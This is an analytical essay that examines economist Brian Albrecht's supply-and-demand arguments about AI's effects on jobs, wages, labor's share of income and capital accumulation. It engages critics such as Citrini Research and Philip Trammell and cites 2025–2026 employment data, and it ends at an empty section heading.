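# Brian Albrecht's price-theory analysis of AI, jobs, capital and competition

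## Price theory and the forecast of an AI-driven economic collapse

Brian C. Albrecht is an economist who argues that ordinary supply-and-demand reasoning is enough to assess most claims about what artificial intelligence will do to jobs, inequality and market power. He received his doctorate from the University of Minnesota in 2020, and he writes the newsletter Economic Forces with Josh Hendrickson, who chairs the economics department at the University of Mississippi. Some of his academic work is on markups, the gap between what a firm charges and what its product costs to make. In *Markups and Business Dynamism across Industries*, Albrecht and Decker (2026) tested whether US industries whose markups rose between the 1980s and the 2010s also lost dynamism, meaning the entry of new firms and the movement of jobs, as theories of market power predict. They did not find this pattern, and more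 often found the reverse. Albrecht is also chief economist of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a nonprofit that researches competition policy and regulation. ICLE says that it is privately funded, takes no government grants, does no "contract" research and has "industry partners" among its supporters. Its statement does not name these partners, and InfluenceWatch, a watchdog site, reports that ICLE does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI companies help to pay for Albrecht's work. This matters much more for his views on antitrust than for an argument about comparative advantage, which readers can check for themselves.

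Price theory uses supply, demand and relative prices to trace how people and firms adjust when something changes. If electricity becomes more expensive, a price theorist asks who will use less of it, what they will use instead, and what then happens to the price of the substitute. On his website, Albrecht traces his approach to Milton Friedman, George Stigler and Gary Becker, who made the method famous at the University of Chicago.

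Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the method is outdated. In a passage quoted in Kling's *Tyler Cowen on the state of economics and AI*, he writes that the explicit ties between empirical economics and "intuitive microeconomic reasoning" are "being cut". One of his examples is a machine-learning model that predicts stock returns from 360,000 factors and has pricing errors 54.8 percent smaller than those of the classic six-factor model. That is too many factors for anyone to hold in mind, so no one has an intuition about why the model works.

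Albrecht (2026), in *Price theory. RIP?*, agrees with Cowen that price theory has declined in academic publishing, and that nobody builds a career on having thought clearly about supply and demand. But he distinguishes price theory as a research technique from price theory as the reasoning economists use to judge whether a technique addresses a sensible question and gives a plausible answer. He argues that a model with 360,000 factors increases the need for such reasoning, because its users must look outside the model to judge whether it has captured a real mechanism or noise. He also draws on Lynne Kiesling's argument in Knowledge Problem's *AI, Price Theory, and the Future of Economics Research* that AI raises the return to economic reasoning, because coding and data cleaning become cheaper and judgment about what is worth studying becomes the scarce input.

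Albrecht's favorite example is the inflation that followed the Covid pandemic. Many commentators blamed corporate greed, since profits rose along with prices. Albrecht replies that a firm facing higher costs can pass on only part of the increase, so its margin shrinks, and that widening margins therefore point to stronger demand. This inference depends more on the shape of the demand curve than he suggests. Suppose a firm's customers buy 3 percent less for every 1 percent rise in price, wherever the price starts. The firm's most profitable price is then one and a half times its cost. When the cost rises from $10 to $12, the price rises from $15 to $18 and the margin widens from $5 to $6, even though demand hasn't changed. Supply and demand give a definite answer here only after someone assumes a shape for the demand curve, and Albrecht's arguments about AI depend on the same kind of assumption.

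### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a memo written with the investor Alap Shah and dated June 30, 2028. Citrini describes the memo, better known by its headline "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", as "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, AI agents take over the work of software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies lay people off and spend the saved wages on more computing power, which makes further layoffs possible. According to Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026), the results are unemployment of 10.2%, a 38% fall in the S&P 500 share index, and defaults that spread from loans to software companies into the $13 trillion mortgage market. Share prices dipped in the week of publication, and Bloomberg's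 *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the memo, which it called a "self-published work of fiction", was partly to blame.

In the scenario, labor's share of income also falls from 56% to 46%. The labor share is the fraction of total income that goes to workers; the rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of capital. The starting figure is close to the official US labor share, which has averaged 55.6% this decade. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the share had dropped to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* that it was down to 52.8% by the second quarter of 2026. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the decline mostly predate the AI boom.

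Albrecht (2026) answered the memo four days after it came out, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*. He disputes the inference from disrupted companies to a collapsing economy. He doesn't contest the company-level predictions, and allows that some of them may come true.

### Income, spending and the brake of prices

Citrini's memo describes the output of AI as "Ghost GDP", which appears in the national accounts but never circulates among consumers. Albrecht replies that this is impossible, because every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to someone. If a cluster of chips in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 office workers, its owner collects the revenue. On his figure of $28 trillion for US output, a ten-point drop in the labor share would move $2.8 trillion a year from workers to owners, which he calls a massive shift. But owners consume part of their income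 and save the rest, and their savings finance investment, a great deal of which is going into the data-center boom.

This is right as a point about accounting, and it identifies a real confusion. Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom* lists both a recession from the second quarter of 2027 and mid-to-high single-digit growth in nominal GDP among the memo's details. In any quarter when nominal GDP grows that fast, total spending does too, so someone must be doing that spending.

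The identity between output and income also holds in a recession. It means that all income belongs to someone, but it doesn't determine how much income there will be. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods. Households earn $100, spend $80 and save $20, which firms borrow to invest. Then households become worried and try to save $30. Unless firms want to borrow the extra $10, sales fall to $90, firms cut production to match, and incomes fall to $90. Incomes then fall further as people who lost their jobs spend less, with output equal to income at every stage.

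That depends on whether owners spend and invest as much as the workers would have. If workers spend 95 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 60 (invented figures, but not far-fetched ones), a shift of $2.8 trillion from workers to owners cuts consumption by about $1 trillion a year, and investment must rise by the same amount to make up for it. Lichtenberg reports that Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities, whose reply to Citrini was similar to Albrecht's, argued that the scenario requires labor income to collapse and owners to spend nothing at all. By the arithmetic above, though, it requires only that investment rise too little to replace the lost consumption.

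Some of the investment Albrecht counts on creates income abroad. Roytburg reports that US net imports of large computers, the customs category for AI servers, reached an annual pace of $450 billion in mid-2026, up from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023. In calculating GDP, an imported server is counted as investment and then subtracted as an import, so buying one adds nothing to US output. The boom could also stop. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, calls AI-driven spending "probably pretty fragile". He thinks high share prices support demand more than data-center construction does and are even more fragile, though he sees little sign so far of financial weakness that would amplify a downturn. The kind of slump he has in mind would come from investors losing faith in AI, which is nearly the opposite of Citrini's story.

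Citrini describes a spiral of layoffs with "no natural brake". Albrecht argues that prices are the brake. When AI makes routine cognitive work abundant, the price of that work falls, people buy more of it, and they have money left over for other things. Flight adds that computing costs would also act as a brake, because replacing office workers on Citrini's scale would take far more computing power than is now in use. The price of computing would rise, and firms would keep human workers wherever it exceeded the cost of employing them.

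Albrecht writes that panics and downward spirals happen, but that dampening is the default, and anyone who predicts otherwise must explain specifically what overrides it. He says Citrini never does. That seems too quick, because household debt, which the memo includes, could be the explanation. A family that earns $10,000 a month and pays $3,000 on its mortgage spends 30% of its income on the loan. If wages and prices both fall by a fifth, the family can afford the same groceries as before, but the mortgage now takes 37.5% of its income. Falling prices steady the market for goods but strain anyone who owes a fixed sum. Albrecht mentions the mortgage defaults when he summarizes the memo but does not return to them. A central bank could remove much of the strain by keeping the general price level from falling, so Citrini's spiral also depends on the central bank failing to do so.

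He also objects on grounds of scale. When the software company ServiceNow loses revenue because its clients have cut staff, those clients save the money it loses. No one can infer what will happen to 160 million workers and 6 million firms from the most exposed handful. Half of all jobs are in fields like health care, construction and government, which change much more slowly. These points refute an argument based on software companies alone, but they are weaker against a broad shock to office work. A six-point rise in the unemployment rate would put about 9.6 million more people out of work. If white-collar jobs are half the total, as Citrini supposes, that is 12% of them, assuming nobody who loses one finds another job. Losing that many within two years would be extraordinary, but the size of the economy does not make it impossible. The rise in unemployment would depend on how quickly displaced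 workers found other jobs.

### Comparative advantage and the human wage

Albrecht addresses that question with comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than another producer would, which is possible even for a producer that is worse at everything. Suppose that in an hour a human can do one unit of coding or one unit of in-person care, and an AI can do 100 units of coding or 10 of care. The AI gives up 10 units of coding for each unit of care it provides, while the human gives up only 1, so the human has the comparative advantage in care.

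Dividing the work this way produces much more. With one hour of AI time and ten hours of human time, if the AI does the caring and the humans write the code, they produce 10 units of each. If they swap tasks, they still produce 10 units of care, but 100 of code.

Albrecht calls it a mathematical necessity that humans have a comparative advantage in something. This is true only if the AI's lead differs between tasks; if it were exactly ten times better at everything, neither side would have a comparative advantage. More importantly, the theorem determines which work people do but doesn't determine their pay. Albrecht concedes that wages may fall in the tasks people keep, and treats the fall as the adjustment that makes them competitive. In his example, the AI is ten times as productive as a human in care and 100 times as productive in writing code. If an hour of AI costs *R*, it can provide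 a human's hourly output of care for *R*/10, and no buyer will pay a human more than that for the same thing. The human can therefore earn at most *R*/10 an hour in care and *R*/100 writing code, and these limits fall as AI gets cheaper.

So do the prices of care and code. The table compares an hour of AI at $200 with an hour at $20 for a person who earns the ceiling wage and pays $1,000 in rent.

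| | AI at $200 an hour | AI at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a unit of care | $20 | $2 |
| Price of a unit of code | $2 | $0.20 |
| Human wage per hour of care | $20 | $2 |
| Units of care an hour's wage buys | 1 | 1 |
| Units of code an hour's wage buys | 10 | 10 |
| Hours of work to pay the rent | 50 | 500 |

The worker can still buy as much of anything AI can make, but less of the goods that need scarce land or energy, whose prices do not fall with *R*. The size of the loss depends on the share of the budget spent on such goods. For someone who always spends 30% of income on them, a tenfold fall in the price of AI cuts real income roughly in half, since 10 to the power 0.3 is about 2. The loss is larger if data centers bid up the price of land and power. But *R* can fall only so far, because AI runs on electricity and *R* cannot stay below the cost of that power for long. Trammell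 and Korinek, economists at Stanford and the University of Virginia, similarly find that wages in an economy that automates all production may rise or fall, depending partly on the importance of natural resources.

Albrecht limits his claim to the present and the near future, when, he says, there is still labor to trade. He leaves the usual retort about horses, which engines replaced altogether, for a later post.

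His example also assumes that a buyer can hand each task separately to whoever does it more cheaply. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and models work as a fixed sequence of steps, all of which must be completed. A human who gives AI a single step has to check the result, but one who gives it several steps in a row, called a chain, checks only the last. Each chain therefore needs one check, whatever its length, and having a human do a step in the middle breaks the chain and adds another check.

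One of their examples has three steps, measured in units of human time. The first takes 25 units by hand. With AI, each attempt also takes 25 units of prompting and checking and succeeds 95% of the time, so the expected total is 26.3. The second takes 6 units by hand, or 3.5 per attempt with AI at a 30% success rate, for an expected 11.7. The third takes 8 units by hand, or 4 per attempt with AI at a 90% success rate, for an expected 4.4. If each step is assigned separately, the human does the first two and the AI does the third, for a total of 35.4 units. But if the AI does all three and the human checks only the end product, each attempt takes 4 units and succeeds about 26% of the time, for an expected 15.6. The AI therefore does the second step too, even though the human could do that step alone in about half the time.

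The order of the work also matters. In another of their examples, a workflow has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that do not. When the two kinds alternate, the cheapest plan uses no AI. When the suitable steps are adjacent, the AI does both. The authors find some evidence of this in data on actual use, where AI-performed steps cluster together and similar steps are more likely to go to AI when their neighbors do. A language model ordered the tasks in one of their two datasets, but the results also hold in business processes that practitioners had ordered.

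None of this refutes Albrecht's theorem. Demirer and colleagues compare the human time each method takes on a given step and set the running cost of AI to zero, whereas his argument depends on an hour of AI having a cost because it has other uses. Their result is also local, because it holds the rest of the workflow fixed. But it does undermine the practice of listing things people do more cheaply and concluding that people will keep doing them. In the model, greater reliability only moves steps toward AI. People would still have a comparative advantage in something, but it could be much narrower than in-person care and might consist of checking the output at the end.

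### Bank tellers and the amount of work

Finally, Albrecht argues that the amount of work to be done is not fixed. Automation lowers costs and prices, so consumers can afford more and start buying things that nobody found worth selling before. He points out that Citrini's own memo describes plenty of new activity: software agents book trips and shop around again for insurance, and their use of computing grows tenfold in a year.

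His historical example is the cash machine. He writes that it made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the number of tellers rose, even though people had expected the machines to eliminate tellers. The employment figures support his claim about teller numbers. *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (Conversable Economist, 2015) relates that teller employment held steady and even rose slightly as the machines spread, based on figures the economist James Bessen assembled from scattered sources.

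The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number of US bank tellers at 560,000 in 2010 and expected it to grow by 1% over the following decade. By 2025 it had fallen 39%, to 339,200, and the bureau projects a further 13% drop by 2035. The number of branches peaked above 90,000 in 2010 and had fallen by roughly 20,000 by 2023, according to the Richmond Fed (2025). On these figures, fewer branches account for about half of the decline in tellers and fewer tellers per branch for the rest, though the split is rough because credit unions employ tellers too. The bureau's explanation is that customers who deposit checks by phone have less reason to visit a branch, and that newer cash machines handle more of what tellers used to do.

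The bank teller example supports Albrecht for the decades when cash machines took over one part of the job and customers still came to the branch, but it counts against him after a different technology made those visits unnecessary. An observer in 2010 who extrapolated from the cash machine would have been wrong, as the government's own forecasters were. AI could resemble either technology, and supply and demand alone are not enough to predict which.

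One could defend Albrecht by citing the occupations that mobile banking created. Vanguard's chief economist, in Fortune (2026), lists cybersecurity analysts and payment-platform engineers among them. These examples support the general claim that work is not fixed, but relying on them means giving up the specific claim about tellers. The new occupations also do little for the tellers themselves. Teller jobs typically require a high-school diploma and a short period of training, so few tellers are likely to have become payment-platform engineers.

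Albrecht accepts that past transitions were painful for real people and that this one will be too. He does not say how long the pain might last. The most awkward precedent on that point is the "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for the stretch of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per head grew and wages stagnated. Lichtenberg reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised it in defense of the Citrini scenario. The pause is consistent with Albrecht's principles, because the output was still somebody's income and workers still had a comparative advantage in something. Allen thinks that Britain and the United States have been in another such pause since the early 1970s.

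## Whether AI could end the demand for human work

In May 2026, Albrecht responded to the argument that because AI can do what people do, it will make them obsolete, just as tractors made horses obsolete. In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht (2026) finds this argument in Elon Musk's forecast that AI will "replace all jobs" and in Dario Amodei's description of AI as "a general labor substitute". Amodei is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. RethinkX's *What do you mean by this time we are the horses?* (2026) defends the comparison outright. The economist Wassily Leontief was already writing about the same worry in the early 1980s.

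The US had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, but by 1960 about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses per person held steady or grew during the 600 years before 1900, first in England and later in the US, and predictions that technology would make horses redundant kept failing. A long history of finding new work therefore doesn't guarantee that people will keep finding it. Albrecht argues that people are different because horses basically had one job, while people can do many kinds of work and want many kinds of things.

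Albrecht says the post draws on a new working paper, which he describes as mostly basic accounting. He doesn't give the paper's title, and neither does *Why Humans Are (Probably) Not Headed for the Glue Factory*, the shorter version on the blog of his employer, the International Center for Law and Economics. The post therefore has to be judged without the paper.

### What would count as a collapse

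Albrecht defines a collapse as human labor demand of exactly zero, which means that no spending pays for human work at any point in the supply chain. A cup of coffee requires work from the barista, the roaster, the trucker, the farmer and the people who built the truck. All of that work would have to disappear, and the same would have to be true of every other product people buy. Leontief built his career on tracing purchases back through the industries behind them in this way.

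Zero demand for human work is a very strict standard. Even horses did not meet it, since 3 million remained in 1960, about 89% below the peak. People who fear the fate of the horse usually have a fall of roughly that size in mind, and showing that demand will not reach zero does not rule it out.

In Albrecht's accounting, total demand for labor depends on how much people spend, how much of that spending goes to activities that use human labor, and how much labor each activity uses. Suppose households spend $60 on products, where 20 cents of each dollar pays for labor, and $40 on services, where 80 cents does. Workers receive $12 from the products and $32 from the services, for a total of $44. If AI replaces every worker who makes the products and spending stays the same, workers receive only the $32 from services. But if the products also become cheaper and households move $20 of their spending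 to services, workers receive $48, which is more than the original $44.

Albrecht is wrong to add that the horse argument needs all three channels "to go wrong simultaneously". The three quantities are multiplied together, so the total is zero if any one of them is zero. If AI also removes the labor from the services, workers receive nothing, however much people spend. He can fairly say that the argument requires labor to disappear from every activity people still pay for, which is still a demanding condition.

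### When cheaper AI creates jobs

Albrecht writes that nobody wants labor for its own sake. A restaurant hires waiters because it wants someone to take orders and reassure customers. Economists call this derived demand, meaning that demand for an input exists only because buyers want what the input produces. In *LAIbor Economics*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Autor (2026) suggests testing for it by asking, if we all decided not to go to work today, "Would we be missed?"

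Cheaper AI affects derived demand in two ways. Firms use AI in place of workers, so each unit of output needs less labor (the substitution effect). Their costs and prices also fall, customers buy more, and the extra output needs more labor (the scale effect). Albrecht describes the two effects in words and credits the economists Hicks and Marshall. The standard formula is that when the price of AI falls by 1%, labor demand changes by

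AI's share of costs × (elasticity of product demand − elasticity of substitution) percent.

The first elasticity is the percentage by which customers increase their purchases when the product's price falls by 1%. The second is the percentage by which firms raise their use of AI relative to labor when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. The table applies the formula to two invented industries in which AI makes up 20% of costs and its price falls by 10%.

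| | Custom software | Payroll processing |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of product demand | 2 | 0.3 |
| Elasticity of substitution | 0.8 | 2 |
| Change in cost and price | −2% | −2% |
| Change in output | +4% | +0.6% |
| Change in labor per unit of output | −1.6% | −4% |
| Change in labor demand | +2.4% | −3.4% |
| Change in customers' total spending | +2% | −1.4% |

Programmers gain when software gets cheaper because clients would commission much more of it, but payroll clerks lose because companies don't run payroll more often when it costs less.

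The formula holds for small changes in AI's price, with wages fixed and competition passing the whole saving on to customers. If the price falls a lot, the payroll clerks do worse than the formula suggests, because AI's share of costs grows as firms switch to it. Better AI may also raise the elasticity of substitution. If AI and people became perfect substitutes, firms would use only the cheaper of the two, and Albrecht accepts that the result would be obvious. In a mid-2026 podcast interview with Eric Seufert, *AI's impact on the labor market (with Brian Albrecht)*, he said he doesn't think anyone believes we are remotely close to perfect substitution.

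When AI automates part of a job, it first frees up some of the worker's time. Albrecht cites experiments in which AI helped support agents resolve 15% more issues an hour, cut the time for a writing task by 40% and let programmers finish an exercise 55.8% faster. The AI in those experiments was far weaker than what firms can buy now. He expects workers to spend the saved time reviewing, dealing with clients and making judgment calls.

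That depends on the job having other tasks. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas argues that the outcome depends on how elastic consumer demand is and how many tasks a job contains, and worries more than most people about trucking and warehousing. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) divides jobs into carrying out work and judging it. When AI reduces the need for human execution by 10%, total human labor falls by 7.5% in one of its example occupations and by 5.7% in another, where judging makes up more of the job. The model assumes that people will always do some of the judging, because of certification and legal liability. Albrecht reasons similarly about surgery, aviation and structural engineering, where he says one error can cost more than automation saves. He concedes that this could change.

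### Where the saved dollar goes

When workers do lose out, Albrecht asks what customers do with the money they save. If AI does his taxes for less, he told Seufert, he might spend the difference on a running coach. For humans to lose their work as horses did, every such saving would have to be spent on things made without people.

The table shows that customers often save less than workers lose. Suppose the payroll industry has sales of $100 million, of which $80 million goes to workers. Their pay falls by about $2.7 million, but customers save only $1.4 million because the other $1.3 million goes to AI suppliers. Even if customers spent their whole saving on running coaches and the like, that would replace about half of the lost pay, and the rest would depend on what the AI suppliers bought. In custom software, customers save nothing. They spend more on it than before, so they have less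 for everything else.

The price of AI matters too. If AI does a $100 job for $98, a worker loses $100 and somebody else has $2 more to spend. Albrecht told Seufert he finds this middle case, which he associates with the economist Daron Acemoglu, implausible because any productive AI makes the economy larger. Early evidence supports him on the size of the savings. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) finds that the firms most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labor with 3 cents of AI, which leaves 97 cents for customers or owners. It cautions that this does not mean AI will replace labor in the economy as a whole.

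Albrecht's evidence on where such savings go starts with software. In the industries that buy the most software relative to their size, workers receive 67% of value added, against 55% in those that buy the least. He concludes that the scale effect outweighed the substitution effect, but the figures cannot show that. An industry that expands spends proportionally more on both workers and software, so expansion alone doesn't change labor's share. The higher share could mean that software is a poor substitute for people, or equally that some industries buy more software because they employ more office workers. Albrecht also cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection that the number of software developers will grow 17.9% between 2024 and 2034. The bureau's forecast for bank tellers in 2010 is a reason not to rely on this projection, and Albrecht allows that it "could be completely off".

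Albrecht's longer-run historical evidence is better. In 1929 most consumer spending went to goods. Today about two-thirds goes to services, where workers consistently receive more of each dollar spent. James Bessen found the same forces within single industries. Power looms reduced the labor needed to make a yard of cloth, but cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it, and textile employment rose for decades. Once demand neared saturation, further automation cut jobs. Steel and cars followed the same pattern. Albrecht concludes that the useful question is which phase each industry has reached.

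He also uses work by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than 75% of the historical shift between agriculture, manufacturing and services to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. If people moved to services mainly because they got richer, then AI that makes them richer still should move them further toward services, even as it makes other things cheap. But people who bought more health care as they got richer wanted to be well, and they paid for nurses and doctors because no machine could do the work. We can't tell from the historical data whether people wanted the services themselves or wanted humans to provide them.

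### Would people still pay for a human?

The economist Philip Trammell has made the most careful case that they would not pay enough. His *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) starts with the opposite view. Some goods are "human-intrinsic", meaning that buyers want a human to provide them, as at a concert. Suppose machine-made goods can add at most 10 units in total to a person's well-being and human-intrinsic goods at most 1, with each extra purchase adding less than the one before. Suppose also that machine-made goods multiply while the supply of human labor stays the same. On Trammell's formula, with one unit of labor per person, labor receives 9% of spending when there is one unit of machine-made goods, 52% when there are five and 99% when there are ten. Labor's share rises because people who have many machine-made goods hardly value another one, so they spend nearly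 all their money on human-intrinsic goods.

Trammell doesn't expect this to happen. Human labor would be scarce, but so would beachfront land and patented products. Armies and litigants may also never have enough machines as long as their rivals keep buying more. Human services also take up the customer's time. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi will not take an ordinary one even if it is free, and a concert competes with any entertainment AI can produce for the same evening.

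Trammell's main argument is that AI will create new products that draw spending away from human services, as new drinks drew it away from Coke. If 7Up had been the only alternative to Coke, Americans would have tired of 7Up as it became more plentiful, and Coke's share of soda spending would have grown. Instead, companies kept inventing other drinks, and the share of original Coke fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today. Trammell cites Hubmer's study of the US, which found that richer people spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive products. The labor share fell anyway, because firms kept finding new uses for capital. This is the strongest evidence against Albrecht's reading of the shift to services, since spending can move toward labor-intensive products while those products come to contain less labor.

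Albrecht takes the argument seriously but replies that new AI products would have to draw spending away from every human-intensive category at once. He cites Alex Imas, who argues that richer people spend more on "relational" goods, which they value partly for the person behind them. In experiments that Albrecht describes, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that others could not have it. Exclusivity added 44% to the value of human-made art and 21% to that of AI-made art, which suggests that buyers regard AI art as easy to copy. The experiments don't measure what share of their income buyers would spend on human work, which is the quantity in dispute. Trammell adds that the very rich can also compete for status by owning more capital than their neighbors, which employs nobody once machines build the capital.

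### The 4.5% floor

To show how extreme the horse outcome would have to be, Albrecht supposes that AI takes over 85% of the economy, including law, medicine and most management. The remaining 15% of spending goes to things like elder care, in-person teaching, live performance and skilled trades, and at least 30% of that pays for human labor. Workers then receive at least 4.5% of all income (0.15 × 0.30), which he calls "the absolute lowest possible bound".

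Albrecht's figure is a bound only if both of its inputs are bounds, and he assumed both. If the inputs were 5% and 20%, the result would be 1%. His list also mixes two kinds of work. Some people will always want to see a human on stage, but someone with a leaking pipe just wants it fixed, and will hire a human plumber only until a robot can do the job as well for less.

Trammell could accept the figure without changing his mind. He writes that labor's share might settle at a very low level, "say less than 5%", and that this would concentrate wealth and influence in much the same way as a share of zero. He and Albrecht hardly disagree about the facts here, but Albrecht is answering people who say that human work will disappear, while Trammell is asking who will hold wealth and influence in the future.

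Albrecht's figure is too low because he assigns no human labor to the automated 85%, though AI itself may need some. *No Last Mile* (2026) models the human work of testing, auditing and updating AI systems, which continues because the world keeps changing. Under cautious assumptions, this work alone earns a mid-single-digit percentage of income in the long run, though the model is deliberately simple and leaves out market power.

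Albrecht stresses that labor's share of income can fall without demand for labor falling, because total income may grow faster than labor's share shrinks. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI reduces labor's share whenever the elasticity of substitution is above 1, but reduces wages only when it is above about 3. Between those values, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of the total.

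If the labor share fell from 56% to the floor of 4.5%, output would have to grow about 12-fold to keep total labor income unchanged. That would take roughly 85 years at 3% annual growth and 26 years at 10%. If AI took over 85% of the economy in 20 years, output would have to grow by more than 13% a year to keep total labor income from falling.

### The job figures for 2025 and 2026

Albrecht told Seufert that the data on jobs were "quite messy still". He said the best-known finding, a decline in entry-level work exposed to AI, seemed to be holding up, but that blaming AI requires some idea of what would have happened without it. He expects economists to argue about 2024 for years, as they did about the productivity boom of the 1990s. He also worries about the political response. Unemployment insurance might be too weak if many people lose their jobs, but most proposals he has seen, such as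 taxes or bans on data centers, would hold back productivity.

The entry-level finding comes from "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a study of ADP payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) describe their August revision of the study in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the least exposed. The first group is therefore 19% smaller than if it had kept pace with the second. A year earlier, this gap was 15%. The researchers see no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job loss.

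Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employ. Young people's employment has fallen in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, but is flat or rising where AI mainly assists workers. This is roughly what the Hicks-Marshall formula predicts if the elasticity of substitution is high for beginners, whose knowledge comes largely from textbooks, and low for people with years of practice.

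Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates for the pattern and that others pointed to overhiring by technology companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. They also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and that part of it began before generative AI was widely used. They do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

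Broader data show little effect of AI on employment so far. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), a San Francisco Fed note, found no reduction in job postings at firms or in industries that had adopted more AI, though it did not look at particular occupations. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab found no clear effect on employment in October. Albrecht quotes Anthropic's chief executive as a believer in the horse outcome, but the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, sees no significant impact on the US labor market so far, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

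In the ADP records, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI grew about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, against about 6% for the whole sample, according to GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*, a news summary of the payroll study. Since the number of the youngest workers in these jobs fell, the number of older ones must have risen. The Economist estimates that AI has created 1 million US jobs, according to Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026). This growth fits Albrecht's account, but it would also fit an economy that was expanding for other reasons while AI slowed hiring in the exposed jobs. Unemployment among recent graduates, however, reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier, and SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, thinks AI may be part of the reason.

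## Whether capital could take all income, and who would pay a capital tax

Trammell's concern about who will hold wealth goes back to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay he wrote with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that once AI and robots can do all work, labor's share of income will fall toward zero, and that a global and highly progressive tax on capital will then be "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) disputes both claims.

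The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Most economists rejected this as an account of the past, and so do Trammell and Patel. A third hammer adds little when a worker has only two hands, so each unit of capital earns less as capital accumulates, while workers with more equipment earn more. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop limiting inequality once robots can use the equipment in place of workers.

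Ownership would then matter far more than it does now. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, US income before redistribution scores 0.42 and wealth scores 0.75. Trammell and Patel put share ownership at well over 0.9, and the poorer half of Americans own 1% of publicly traded shares. They claim that after full automation, capital income would far exceed wages and the biggest savers would keep pulling further ahead of everyone else. They don't say when full automation will come, and they allow that wages could then be very high in absolute terms.

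### How far capital would accumulate

Much depends on the elasticity of substitution, this time between capital and labor. In Albrecht's example, a 10% rise in wages relative to the cost of equipment leads firms to use 20% more equipment per worker, so the elasticity is 2. As capital per worker grows, capital's share of income rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Suppose capital receives 40% of income and capital per worker quadruples. If the elasticity is 2, capital's share rises to 57%. If it is 0.5, the share falls to 14%, because the return on each machine falls by a larger factor than the number of machines rises.

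Albrecht says most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are well below 1. Trammell and Patel agree, and cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. Albrecht also finds it plausible that AI will make substitution easier and raise capital's share, but he disagrees with them about how far the share would rise.

Albrecht works this out with supply and demand curves for capital. The demand curve shows what firms will pay to use one more machine, which falls as the number of machines grows. The supply curve shows the return savers require, which must compensate them for postponing consumption (Albrecht puts this at 3–5% a year) and cover depreciation, the yearly loss in a machine's value. In his benchmark, savers require the same return however much capital exists, so the supply curve is flat. Accumulation stops where the curves cross. They must cross if the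 elasticity is below 1, because the return on capital eventually falls toward zero, but they may not if it is above 1, because the return never falls below some positive floor.

Albrecht distinguishes a rising capital share from one that reaches 100%, and describes three scenarios. In the historical scenario, the share stays around 30–40%. In the transition scenario, substitution is easy and the share climbs to perhaps 50–70%, but the curves still cross and labor still matters. In the third, the curves never cross, so capital grows without bound and labor's share goes to zero. He says Trammell and Patel jump to the third scenario without considering the second.

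He also says labor's share could fall to zero if capital and labor are perfect substitutes, which would make labor worthless however much capital exists. In the standard model this is wrong. If a robot does exactly one worker's job, the worker can earn what the robot rents for. With 100 workers and 100 robots, labor gets half of all income, and with 9,900 robots it gets 1%. Here too, labor's share approaches zero only if capital grows without bound.

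A New Yorker article blurred the distinction between these cases. According to the passage in ICLE's *Brian Albrecht Quoted in The New Yorker*, critics objected mainly to the assumption that capital can perfectly substitute for labor. The magazine then reported that Albrecht thinks replacing workers will probably take a long time and that "standard economic principles apply" in the meantime. But Trammell and Patel's argument requires only an elasticity of substitution above 1, and Albrecht devotes most of his reply to that case.

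### The 33% hurdle

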